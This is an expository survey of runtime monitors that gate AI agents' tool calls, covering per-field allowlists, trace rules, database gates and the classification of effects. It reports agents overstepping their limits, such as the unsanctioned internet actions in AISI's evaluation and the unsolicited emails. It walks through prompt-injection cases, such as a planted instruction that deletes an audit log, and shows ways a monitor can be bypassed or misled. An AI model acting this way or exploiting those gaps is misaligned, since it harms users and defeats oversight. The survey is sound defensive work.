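# Runtime monitors that limit the number, order and repetition of AI agents' external actions

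## AI agents, their tools, and the monitor between them

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by choosing and calling outside functions, one step at a time. These calls can search a mailbox, book a flight, pay an invoice or delete a file. A runtime monitor is a program between the agent and the services it uses that decides whether each call may take effect. The most common kind checks each call by its own contents, such as the function, the recipient and the amount. A monitor that also records earlier calls can limit how many payments an agent makes, control the order of its actions and prevent it from repeating an action.

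### The agent loop

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a named function, and a tool call is a request to run that function with given arguments. A third component, the harness, is an ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about a monitor of the same name, gives the example of a user who types "refund the person who sent me money last week". The harness sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model produces a call, `list_transactions()`. The harness runs it and adds the result to the text, so on the next round the model receives the request, its first call and a list of transactions. It then produces a second call, `send_money(recipient, amount)`,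 with a name and amount taken from the list. The harness runs this call and sends the model the bank's confirmation, and the model reports that the task is complete. Longer tasks take dozens of such rounds.

The model only produces text, and as Brooker points out, running a model does nothing to the world by itself. Money moves when the harness executes a call, so the obvious place for a monitor is just before that execution.

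In the example, `list_transactions` leaves the bank account unchanged, while `send_money` is a state-changing call, meaning that it changes something outside the agent. The change it makes to the bank's records is its effect. A mistaken read usually wastes a little time, though it can also bring hostile text into the loop, and a request for a web page can carry data out. Most of the limits that matter apply to state-changing calls because a mistake such as a wrong transfer may be irreversible, but these calls are harder to identify than the tools' names suggest.

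### How calls go wrong

A tool's output goes into the same text as the user's request. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email, web page or calendar invitation that the agent will read, and these can cause the agent to act for the attacker. This is called prompt injection. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent assigned to summarise customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains an injected instruction, and the model responds with a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. Developers train models to resist such instructions, but Tiffany and colleagues judge that the best current safeguards remain vulnerable.

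Agents also make bad decisions when nobody is attacking them. Over a long task, a model can drift from its goal, misread a result or improvise around an obstacle. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" response during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a cyber evaluation. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs and included an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it found no resulting real-world harm.

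A monitor that checks tool calls treats a call the same way whatever caused it. A transfer to the wrong account has the same form whether a stranger's email prompted it or the model misread a table.

### The reference monitor

The remedy comes from operating systems. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force had to plan for computers shared by people with different security clearances. Keeping outsiders away from the machine, the usual defence, could not stop a malicious user who was already allowed to run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's recommended approach, a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. An AI agent is in much the same position as the malicious user. It already holds valid credentials for the mailbox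 and the bank account, so a check at login does not limit what it does with them.

Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism, and all three carry over.

The monitor must always be invoked. Anderson argues that if some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. For an agent, the corresponding condition is complete mediation, which means that every action with an external effect passes through the monitor. This depends more on how the system around the monitor is built than on the monitor's rules. The Aegis system of Yuan and colleagues hooks into the software libraries that agents use to communicate with models, and they state that it gives no protection against calls made outside those libraries. Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, describes a stricter arrangement in which the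 agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to the gateway where the policy applies.

The monitor must be tamper-proof. If it keeps a record of past actions, that record needs the same protection as the monitor's code and rules. An agent that could delete entries from the record could exceed a limit on payments, because the deleted payments would no longer be counted. A hook inside the agent's own process is less tamper-resistant than a separate service, because any tool that runs arbitrary code in that process might alter the hook.

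The monitor must also be small enough for analysis and tests to cover it completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, puts this requirement more strongly, as a need for something capable of proof. Anderson had a low opinion of the alternative, hiring a team of attackers and fixing whatever they found. Such a team can reveal flaws, but its failure to find any does not show that the system is secure.

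Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this confinement did not apply whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, as it had to for input and output. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

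One popular design, in which a second language model checks whether the agent's calls look safe, is hard to reconcile with the size requirement because nobody can test such a model completely. Tiffany and colleagues let their monitor query a model with narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, but only as an extra condition on calls that the fixed rules already permit. When they estimate what their monitor would stop in the worst case, they count all these model-based checks as passed.

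All three requirements concern how the monitor enforces rules, and none covers whether the rules are good. A small, correct, tamper-proof monitor will enforce a badly chosen limit as reliably as a well-chosen one.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, write out the monitor's work as a cycle. Let $s_k$ be the state before step $k$, meaning whatever the rules need to know about the past. The agent proposes a call $t_k$. The monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow:

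$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

A policy $\Pi$ then maps that projected state to Allow or Block. On Allow, the tool runs and $s'_{k+1}$ becomes the current state. On Block, the tool does not run and the state stays at $s_k$. (The monitor also has to tell the agent something, and what it should do with a refused call is a question of its own.)

With a limit of one refund per order, the state can be as simple as a count of refunds for each order. A first refund would raise the count from 0 to 1, which the policy allows. A second would raise it to 2, so the monitor blocks the call and the count remains 1. Sapien instead checks the call beforehand without changing anything, and updates its record only after the call has returned, so that later rules can refer to the result.

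A runtime monitor has to decide whether to allow a call before the call takes effect. Logging tools record a call after the attempt, which helps investigators but doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. AISI's security team noticed its agents' activity after the fact, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system.

### Why the monitor sits outside the model

Training and careful prompting also reduce the number of bad calls. Brooker grants that they help an agent succeed at its task, but he considers them insufficient for safety. He argues that people build agents because models are flexible and find solutions nobody planned. Reasoning firmly about what an agent can do requires restricting that flexibility, and doing so inside the model undermines the reason for building the agent. A deterministic check outside the model restricts only the calls it makes, leaving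 it free to plan.

The check's result also does not depend on what the model believes. AISI could not establish how far the model in its test recognised that its actions reached real people. In the most serious case, the agent searched the open internet and found a software repository that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog. An instruction to attack only the exercise's own systems would do little to prevent that mistake, since a model can follow the instruction as it understands it and still attack the wrong target. A rule that lists permitted addresses produces the same result whatever the model takes the repository to be. AISI similarly concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, and it is now adding finer network controls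 and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

A monitor of this kind works from the call and the record, and much of what makes a call right or wrong is in neither. For example, it can't tell whether an email to the correct address contains a truthful summary, because that depends on what the summary means. Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out also depended on meaning.

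### What to assume about the agent

We assume that the agent may propose any call, with any arguments, in any order and any number of times. Tiffany and colleagues reach this assumption by supposing that an attacker controls the model, whether through injected text, a poisoned memory or altered weights. Although few real attacks gain that much control, a limit that holds against an agent under full hostile control also holds against a confused one, and it still holds when the developer switches to a different model.

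We assume that the monitor, its stored record and the user's request can be trusted. Trusting the monitor means assuming that it meets the first two of Anderson's requirements, so the agent can neither bypass nor alter it.

The record needs more care, because trusting it means trusting only that the calls happened and that the tools returned the recorded results. The text inside a result may still come from an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the text is only an input to a check whose criteria the attacker cannot change. They are right about the criteria, but a forged invoice that reaches the record could still satisfy a rule that looks up invoices there.

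Trusting the request means assuming that it comes from the user and that the user is entitled to what it asks for. If the user asks to delete the wrong file, a monitor that takes its limits from the request has no basis for refusing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also allow for a malicious user. A monitor can handle such a user only if its limits come from somewhere other than the request, such as the company that runs the service. Brooker's refund limits are of this kind, and they apply equally to a dishonest customer and a hijacked agent.

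Some harms fall outside this threat model. If an injected instruction makes the agent give up, the agent makes no call for the monitor to block. The monitor also does not cover the agent's final written answer to the user, which is not a tool call. Finally, a compromised agent could leak information through the timing or order of calls that are each permitted.

### Field rules, traces and trace rules

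A field rule judges one call by its tool name and argument values alone. Example: allow `refund(order, amount)` only if `amount` is below 500.

A trace is the ordered record of the calls an agent has made so far and their results. In one example trace, `get_order(17)` returned a price of 80, and then `refund(17, 80)` returned "done".

A trace rule's verdict depends on both the call and the trace. For example, a trace rule can refuse `refund(order, amount)` if the trace already contains a completed refund for the same order.

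A field rule is a function $\varphi(c)$ and a trace rule is a function $\psi(\tau, c)$, where $c$ is the proposed call, $\tau$ is the trace, and each function returns allow or refuse. A monitor that can evaluate $\psi$ can also evaluate any $\varphi$ by ignoring $\tau$. A monitor that can evaluate only field rules cannot enforce every trace rule, because $\varphi$ must return the same verdict every time it receives the same call, while $\psi$ can allow `refund(17, 80)` once and refuse it afterwards. Tiffany and colleagues make this distinction between stateless and stateful policies.

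Both sorts of rule appear in Brooker's essay. He proposes in prose that a refund may not exceed the original purchase price and that each order may have only one refund. The policy he prints, written in the Cedar language, permits calls to the refund tool when the amount is under 500. That is a field rule, and no condition on the amount can limit each order to one refund.

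## What a per-field allowlist checks and what it cannot see

Brooker's Cedar policy, which permits refunds under 500, is a per-field allowlist with a single entry. Working systems use longer lists and a few conventions for combining the entries. Such lists stop many harmful calls but don't prevent harm that comes from the number or order of calls.

### How field rules work

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language for field rules. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for refused calls. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, measure the length of an array, or match text against a pattern. The fallback ends the run, asks the user what to do, or returns an error message to the agent.

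When the agent proposes a call, the monitor checks the argument values against the conditions in that tool's rules. It tries the forbid rules first. If none of them applies and an allow rule does, the call runs unchanged. The monitor refuses any call that no rule covers, so whoever writes the list only has to specify what the agent needs, not everything it might do wrong.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. At that point the rules allow the agent to read the latest 20 emails and to send Slack messages to the user's own handle. No rule allows `send_email`, so the monitor refuses the forwarding call and returns an error. The agent then posts the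 summary.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Cedar in the same way in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets only a user named John call a refund tool, and only for amounts below $500. The accompanying text describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the printed condition refuses a refund of exactly $500. A forbid rule overrides any permit, and Cedar denies a call that matches no rule. A rule's conditions can read the caller's identity and, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a field named `context.input`, which holds the current call's parameters. That field does not include the results of earlier calls.

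Field rules are good at catching whatever is wrong inside one call, such as a stranger's address, another customer's account or an oversized payment. A recipient rule still blocks a payment to a stranger that is split into small parts, because every part carries the wrong account. Shi and colleagues compare their rules, which check arguments, with a defence that only removes unneeded tools before the agent starts. That defence must either remove a tool, which breaks legitimate work, or allow it with any arguments. Their rules cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, from 39.9% to 1.0%.

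A monitor with no memory is also easier to run. It keeps no record that an attacker could alter, and it can restart, or run as several copies side by side, without losing anything. Because a list of field rules defines a set of permitted calls, a program can compare two lists exactly. Shi and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether a new list permits anything that the old one refused.

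### The refund agent

Suppose a shop has a customer-service agent that can call `refund(order, amount, account)`. The amount may be at most $100, and the money may go only to the customer's own account. In the style of Progent, the rule is:

```
allow refund when { amount <= 100, account == "C-204" }
```

The harness fills in `C-204` when the customer signs in, and the value stays fixed for the session. It has to come from the sign-in, not from the agent. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) similarly require that the system attach the agent's own identity to each call, outside the arguments the agent controls. Otherwise an agent could escape its rules by claiming to be a different agent.

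The shop has three more limits that the rule does not include. A customer may receive at most $250 in refunds per day. The shop pays a refund only after the returned goods arrive, and it pays each refund only once.

The daily limit fails first. The agent makes three calls:

```
refund(41, 90, "C-204")
refund(42, 90, "C-204")
refund(43, 90, "C-204")
```

Each amount is below $100 and each account is correct, so all three pass. The customer has received $270.

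Now suppose the customer has only promised to send order 41 back. The agent should call `get_return(41)` and wait until the result is "received", but it skips this step and calls `refund(41, 90, "C-204")`. The call passes, although the same call would have been right only after the parcel reached the warehouse.

In the third case, the goods have arrived and the agent correctly calls `refund(41, 90, "C-204")`. The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost and the harness reports a timeout. The agent tries again with the same arguments. The second call is identical to the first, which was correctly allowed, so the monitor allows it too, and the customer receives $180 for a $90 order. A daily limit of $250 would not have caught this either.

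All of these failures can happen without an attacker. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, gives similar cases from other industries. One agent runs in a loop and makes dozens of trades after its total exposure has passed the risk limit. Another approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. According to AWS, every call in these cases would pass a stateless check.

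### Why more field rules do not help

It is tempting to look for a cleverer list. There isn't one, and the reason takes only a few lines.

Let $A$ be the set of calls that the rules permit. Shi and colleagues define it as $A(P) = \{c \mid P(c) = c\}$, the calls that a policy $P$ passes on unchanged. The monitor judges each call separately, so it accepts a trace exactly when every call in the trace belongs to $A$. The accepted traces are therefore all finite sequences over $A$:

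$$A^* = \{\, c_1 c_2 \dots c_n \mid n \ge 0,\ c_i \in A \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

This set is closed under repetition and reordering. If a trace is in it, so is the same trace with one call repeated, with two calls swapped or with one call left out. (A trace also contains the results of the calls, but a field rule ignores them, so they change nothing here.)

A per-field allowlist cannot enforce "at most $k$ refunds" (or "once", where $k = 1$) without blocking refunds entirely. If some refund $r$ is in $A$, then $k+1$ copies of $r$ in a row are in $A^*$. The only way to exclude that trace is to remove $r$ from $A$, which prevents the agent from making that refund even once.

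For "only after", let $g$ be the check that the goods have arrived. Legitimate work needs the trace $g\,r$, so $A$ must contain both calls. But then $A^*$ also contains $r\,g$ and $r$ alone.

A per-field allowlist can't enforce a limit on a total either, although a lower cap on each call delays the violation. With a cap of $m$ dollars per refund and a daily limit of $L$, an agent breaks the limit after $\lfloor L/m \rfloor + 1$ refunds at the cap. If the cap is $100 and the daily limit is $250, that takes three calls. Lowering the cap to $10 raises the number to 26, which an agent in a loop can easily make, and the shop can no longer refund anything that costs more than $10.

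One can test a proposed limit by looking for a forbidden trace in which every call would be fine in some other trace. If there is one, field rules cannot enforce the limit without also blocking legitimate work. Field rules can enforce "No refund above $100", because any trace that breaks it contains a call that is wrong in every trace, but not "No more than $250 a day", because refunds that are each acceptable can add up to more than $250.

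The argument still holds when a check also uses the time of day. AWS's *Temporal policies* mentions separate conditions that restrict a tool by time of day. These make $A$ different in the evening from what it was in the morning, but they don't track how many refunds the agent has made. The same page describes standard Cedar policies as stateless and offers an extended language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* applies Dogwood to a single funds-transfer tool, with rules that use recorded events to count transfers, add up their amounts, require an earlier lookup or let an approval serve only once.

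### When the right value is not known in advance

The refund agent's correct account was known before it started. But in the Sapien paper's task, "refund the person who sent me money last week", nobody can write the recipient into a rule beforehand, because the name is in the transaction history, which the agent has not read yet.

Tiffany and colleagues use this task to show why argument conditions are not enough. A fixed list has to allow every refund that might turn out to be correct. If the sender could be Alice or Bob, $A$ must contain `send_money` to each of them, and both calls stay in $A$ even after the history shows that the sender was Alice. Since the user's prompt names nobody, the list must permit any recipient and any amount. They want a rule that requires the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's entries. That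 rule would still need a limit of one payment, because otherwise a hijacked agent could refund the same sender repeatedly.

AWS's article describes another case of this kind, without an attacker. An agent looks up a customer, hallucinates a different account number from the one it received, and transfers money to the wrong person. The number is well formed and is wrong only because the earlier lookup returned a different one.

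Progent deals with such cases by rewriting the list during the task. In the Slack example, the agent does not know the user's handle at the start. Once a lookup has returned it, a language model proposes a narrower rule that permits messages to that handle alone. The SMT solver then compares the two lists. If the new one permits nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect automatically, and if it permits anything more, it needs approval. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. Between approvals, then, the permitted set can only shrink:

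$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \dots$$

This avoids the closure argument, which assumed a fixed $A$. A list that drops `refund(41, 90, "C-204")` as soon as the refund has gone through would enforce "once". But whatever rewrites the list now has to keep track of past calls. In Progent that is a language model, which first decides from the latest call whether to consider an update. Shi and colleagues give sending an email and writing a file as examples of calls after which no update is needed. A refund is much like those calls, so the model would probably leave its permission in place.

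The guarantee does not cover this gap either. It limits which calls are in the permitted set, so an agent whose set has shrunk to one $90 refund can still issue that refund a hundred times. This is consistent with Progent's stated aim, which is to restrict an agent to the calls its task needs. Shi and colleagues put attacks that stay within those calls outside its scope.

### Checks that read the service's database

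The closure argument also doesn't apply to a check that keeps no record itself but reads one kept elsewhere. For example, before allowing a refund on order 41, a check can query the shop's database for an earlier refund on that order.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind, which they call gates. A gate is a function

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

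that reads the database but never writes to it. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels a reservation even when the airline's policy forbids it, and reports no error. Of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, 78% were silent in this way.

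The cancellation gate checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. This helps when customers lie to get a cancellation that policy forbids. In one such task, agents with gates acted correctly in all 16 runs, while those without gates did so in at most one of 16. Over 250 runs of the full benchmark, four gates together raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

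A deterministic check can make the same mistake every time, and the gates varied in accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues audited the refusals, they found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by a gate for baggage rules were legitimate.

The closure argument does not apply to this gate, because the gate's decision depends on the trace. Let $D(\tau)$ be the state in which the trace $\tau$ leaves the database. The gate computes $g(c, D(\tau))$, so it is a trace rule whose memory is the service's database. For the refund agent, a table of refunds with their dates, orders and amounts is enough to enforce the daily limit and "once", and a field for the parcel's status is enough for "only after". The table may be better than the monitor's own record, since it also contains refunds made by human staff.

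But a gate can distinguish two histories only if they leave different states. Suppose the shop stores only each customer's store-credit balance. A balance of $90 could mean one $90 refund, or two $90 refunds, half of which the customer has spent. The database may also omit what the agent did, because it holds only what the service needed for its business. For example, one of the four airline gates blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session. A booking system does not normally track reads, so this gate needs a record of the session's calls.

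Timing causes further trouble. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, put two rules for the same transfer tool side by side:

```
deny transfer when args.amount > 10;

deny transfer when
  budget.spent(principal.team, 24h) + args.amount
    > budget.limit(principal.team);
```

The first is a field rule, but the second depends on how much the team has already spent. Peng and Wu show how a team can exceed its limit when the application reads that amount from the database and sends it with the request to a stateless policy engine. Suppose a team has spent 9 credits of a limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, both requests give the amount spent as 9, and the engine allows both, which brings the total to 11. Each decision was correct for the amount the engine received, but that amount was out of date by the time the second transfer went through.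 Because the transfers debit different accounts, a database that checks only for conflicting writes to those accounts does not detect the problem.

Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, and list refund history, order status and duplicate-payment checks among the facts it can affect. A human approval step makes the problem worse, because the number can change while somebody is deciding. Stale authorization can also let through the repeated refund from the third failure. If the retry arrives before the first payment appears in the refund table, the gate finds no earlier refund.

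A gate adds little when the service itself refuses forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on the benchmark's retail tasks, whose tools already check many of their own preconditions, and found no improvement (37 successes in 64 runs, against 40 without gates). A shop that can make its refund tool reject a second refund for the same order should probably do that before adding a gate. However, many agents act on services owned by someone else, whose tools the agents' operators cannot change.

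### Compositional policy violations

In *Compositional Policy Violations* (September 2026), Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues call the general problem a compositional policy violation, in which every step satisfies the policy for that step but the execution as a whole violates the policy that governs it. The paper is conceptual. It argues from made-up workflows, mostly in commercial insurance, and proposes a detector without testing it. Three of its four authors give addresses at a company, runctrl.ai. The paper divides these violations into four types.

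The simplest case is the cumulative sum violation. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270. No step checks the total, so the fix is to add a check that keeps a running total. The refund agent's first failure was of the same kind.

In threshold laundering, a check exists but runs too early. Suppose an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, and nothing checks the new total of $285,000. Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for a single quantity, but a workflow often has several, and they become final at different points. A late check also needs the running total from earlier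 steps, so it is no longer a check on one step.

Authority creep concerns who gets to decide. In one example, any account with three or more material exceptions must go to a senior person. The first step finds four. Later steps merge two versions of an address, remove a duplicate loss and dismiss a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial, so the router receives a count of one. Each step stayed within its permissions, but together they settled a question that none of them had the authority to settle. The fix is to trace the count back to the original evidence. The example is less convincing than the category, though, because Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error does not count as authority creep. If the merged address and the duplicate loss were plain errors, there were only ever two real exceptions, and not escalating the account was correct.

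Context collapse happens when summaries lose information that mattered. Suppose an insurance application contains five facts that together call for a referral. Each step condenses the file a little, and each summary is faithful to the one before it, but the reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves the application. To repair this, somebody has to go back to the original application and make the decision again, which can take nearly as much effort as doing the work by hand. A monitor that checks only tool calls can do little about this, because the loss is in the meaning of the text.

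The four types do not cover all of the refund agent's failures. The double payment fits if one treats "once" as a total with a limit of one. The refund before the return fits none of them well, because a required event had not happened yet, whereas the four types would need a quantity to pass a threshold or a summary to lose a fact. For a monitor of tool calls, it is more useful to divide failures by number, order and repetition, because checking each requires different information from the record.

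Kurady and colleagues point out that, besides keeping a record, a monitor that limits a total has to identify whose total it is. A customer who has signed up twice has two daily totals, and both can stay under $250 even if together they exceed it.

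## Recognising which calls change something outside

All of the refund agent's limits depend on the monitor recognising a refund. Suppose the shop also gives the agent a general web tool, `http_request(url, body)`, to look up parcels on couriers' sites. A payment made through that tool moves the same money as `refund(41, 90, "C-204")`, but a monitor that counts calls named `refund` leaves it out of the daily total. Payments are also left out if somebody registers the tool that makes them as read-only.

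### From a call to an effect record

Before it applies any trace rule, the monitor intercepts the call, parses it into a tool name and arguments, decides whether it would change anything outside, and translates it into a standard record. For the refund on order 41, the record might look like this:

```
operation:    refund
target:       order 41
recipient:    account C-204
amount:       90 USD
prior state:  return received, nothing refunded yet
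```

The monitor adds up the amounts to enforce a budget, looks for earlier records with the same target to enforce an ordering rule, and compares the new record with the old ones to prevent duplicates. The prior state helps with the stale authorization that Peng and Wu describe, because the monitor can check again, just before the payment, that nothing has been refunded yet.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, use such a record in ClosureBound, a monitor for agents that load skills (bundles of instructions and code, often written by strangers). They write the translation as

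$$e = \mathcal{N}(x, S)$$

where $x$ is the request as it arrived and $S$ is the current state. The record $e$ has 13 fields. Besides the five above, these cover the kind of data involved, a digest of the arguments, the purpose, the task, the condition that should hold afterwards, the version of the effect's definition, the point at which the action becomes permanent, and the scope within which a repeat counts as the same action. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data. ClosureBound also keeps the prior state only as a digest, which is enough to detect a change but not to undo one.

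$\mathcal{N}$ is a partial function, so some requests have no translation. The result is $\bot$ if the translation fails, if the request is ambiguous, or if no adapter supports it, and ClosureBound then denies the call. Progent also refuses calls that no rule covers, but ClosureBound refuses even a call to a familiar tool if it cannot determine the call's effect.

Each route to an effect needs its own adapter, a piece of trusted code that recognises requests on that route and translates them into records. The adapter for a payment service and the adapter for a payment form in a browser produce the same record, so one budget covers both. An adapter for shell commands often can't determine the payee and the amount before the command runs. In that case, Zhu and Wang's system either denies the command or confines it to a sandbox whose worst possible effect the user has already authorised.

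The monitor also has to check a call's fields together. Suppose an agent may pay vendor A up to $500 on a bill and refund customer B up to $50. If the monitor stored permitted operations, recipients and amounts as three separate lists, it would also allow a $500 refund to customer B. ClosureBound prevents this by comparing the whole record with whole permissions.

Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound's logic on 40 cases they wrote themselves, 32 unsafe and eight harmless, and it decided all of them as intended. When they changed it to trust one shell route by name, without translating the request, a forbidden effect got through. They warn against reading these counts as detection accuracy, and the implementation wasn't connected to real services. The tests therefore support the decision procedure, but they don't show how hard it is to write correct adapters for real services, which is probably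 most of the work.

Text arguments are especially hard to classify. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats database commands, shell text, code patches and configuration files as effects because the receiving program acts on their contents. A comment on a web page can also have an effect if it triggers a bot. The paper's system, CXI, therefore requires every field of every tool to be classified and rejects any call that contains an unknown field. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized effects, and the agents completed 231 of the tasks safely.

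### Labels from HTTP and from tool hints

The step of deciding whether a call changes anything needs information about the tool, and the oldest source is HTTP, the protocol of the web. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET or DELETE, and Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, define what the methods mean. A method is safe if the client uses it without requesting any change. The server may still log or count the visit, as MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists GET as both safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. (A deleted file stays deleted however many times one asks.)

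The HTTP method POST is difficult to classify because services use it both for payments and for long search queries. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft of a new method for such queries, lists whether POST is safe as "potentially no". This matters for agents because many of their tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives an example in which an agent searches for "otters" through a POST request. A monitor that classified calls by HTTP method would put that search in the same category as a bank transfer.

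MCP has labels of its own. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains, each tool has a name and a description of its format, and a server may add hints about the tool's behaviour. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post gives the four hints and their defaults:

| Hint | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it destroy or overwrite, as opposed to only adding? | true |
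| `idempotentHint` | Can one repeat the same call without further effect? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | true |

A tool without hints counts as state-changing, destructive and unsafe to repeat. These are sensible defaults for a monitor, but clients differ in how strictly they follow them, and many servers provide no hints.

The server's developer writes the hints and can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the blog post, hints are no substitute for enforcement, even from an honest server. A monitor can accept a warning from any server, since a false warning only makes the monitor too strict. It needs to trust the source when a hint would relax a rule, as `readOnlyHint: true` does by exempting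 a tool from the budget.

Even truthful hints don't quite provide the information a monitor needs. The Model Context Protocol documentation classes a tool that makes only additive updates as non-destructive. Sending an email is arguably non-destructive by that definition, because it adds a message and removes nothing, but nobody can take the email back.

### The reversibility registry

A third party can label the tools instead of their developers. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers in November 2026. They sort the tools by whether a mistake can be undone:

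| Class | Recovery | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to recover, since the call changes nothing outside | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1 | The agent or its user can restore the exact prior state | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

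More than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible by this count. R1 applies only if somebody recorded the prior state in full, the agent or user already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. A tool that the registry doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted server's hints place it elsewhere.

These labels are draft judgements that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. Only Sufi has reviewed them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings in that review, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, but the review put only two tools in that class. It is evidently much harder to judge how far a change can be undone than whether a call makes a change.

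The comparison with MCP hints supports this. Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 481 of the tools, converted them into the five classes, and got a different class from the registry's for 118. But a budget only needs to know whether a tool changes anything. On that question, their published counts show the hints and the registry agreeing for 446 of the 481 tools, or 93%. For 23 of the other 35, the registry finds no effect and the hints don't mark the tool as read-only, so a monitor that follows the hints would count harmless calls. The remaining 12 have a read-only hint although the registry lists them as state-changing, and ten of these are in R4. If the registry is right about them, a monitor that trusted the hints would leave their effects out of every budget. (This is the error that researchers tested for CapLease, a monitor against repeated actions.)

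A single label per tool is often too coarse because a call's effect depends on its arguments. The registry gives each tool the class of its broadest effect and lets specific rules lower it for narrower calls. These rules need care because a database command that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call functions that write. In the review, the AI proposed R0 for a tool named `browser_find` but overlooked an option that saves the output to a file.

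A call's class can also depend on what has happened since the call. Waghmare and Sufi edited a file, let someone else edit a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original. In all four variants of the test, restoring the file undid the first edit but also erased the second. In Git, a program that records versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost the markers of an unfinished merge. The registry had put that tool in R1.

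Reads need attention too, since a web request can leak data even if it is classed as read-only. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find where different policies would have stopped for approval. They could link an attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A policy that stopped at writes caught 18 of these actions. A policy that also stopped at any web request after the agent had read data caught all 29, but required nine extra approvals over 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional catches came from treating a web request as a possible leak, so they are little evidence of how well the policy would catch other kinds of attack.

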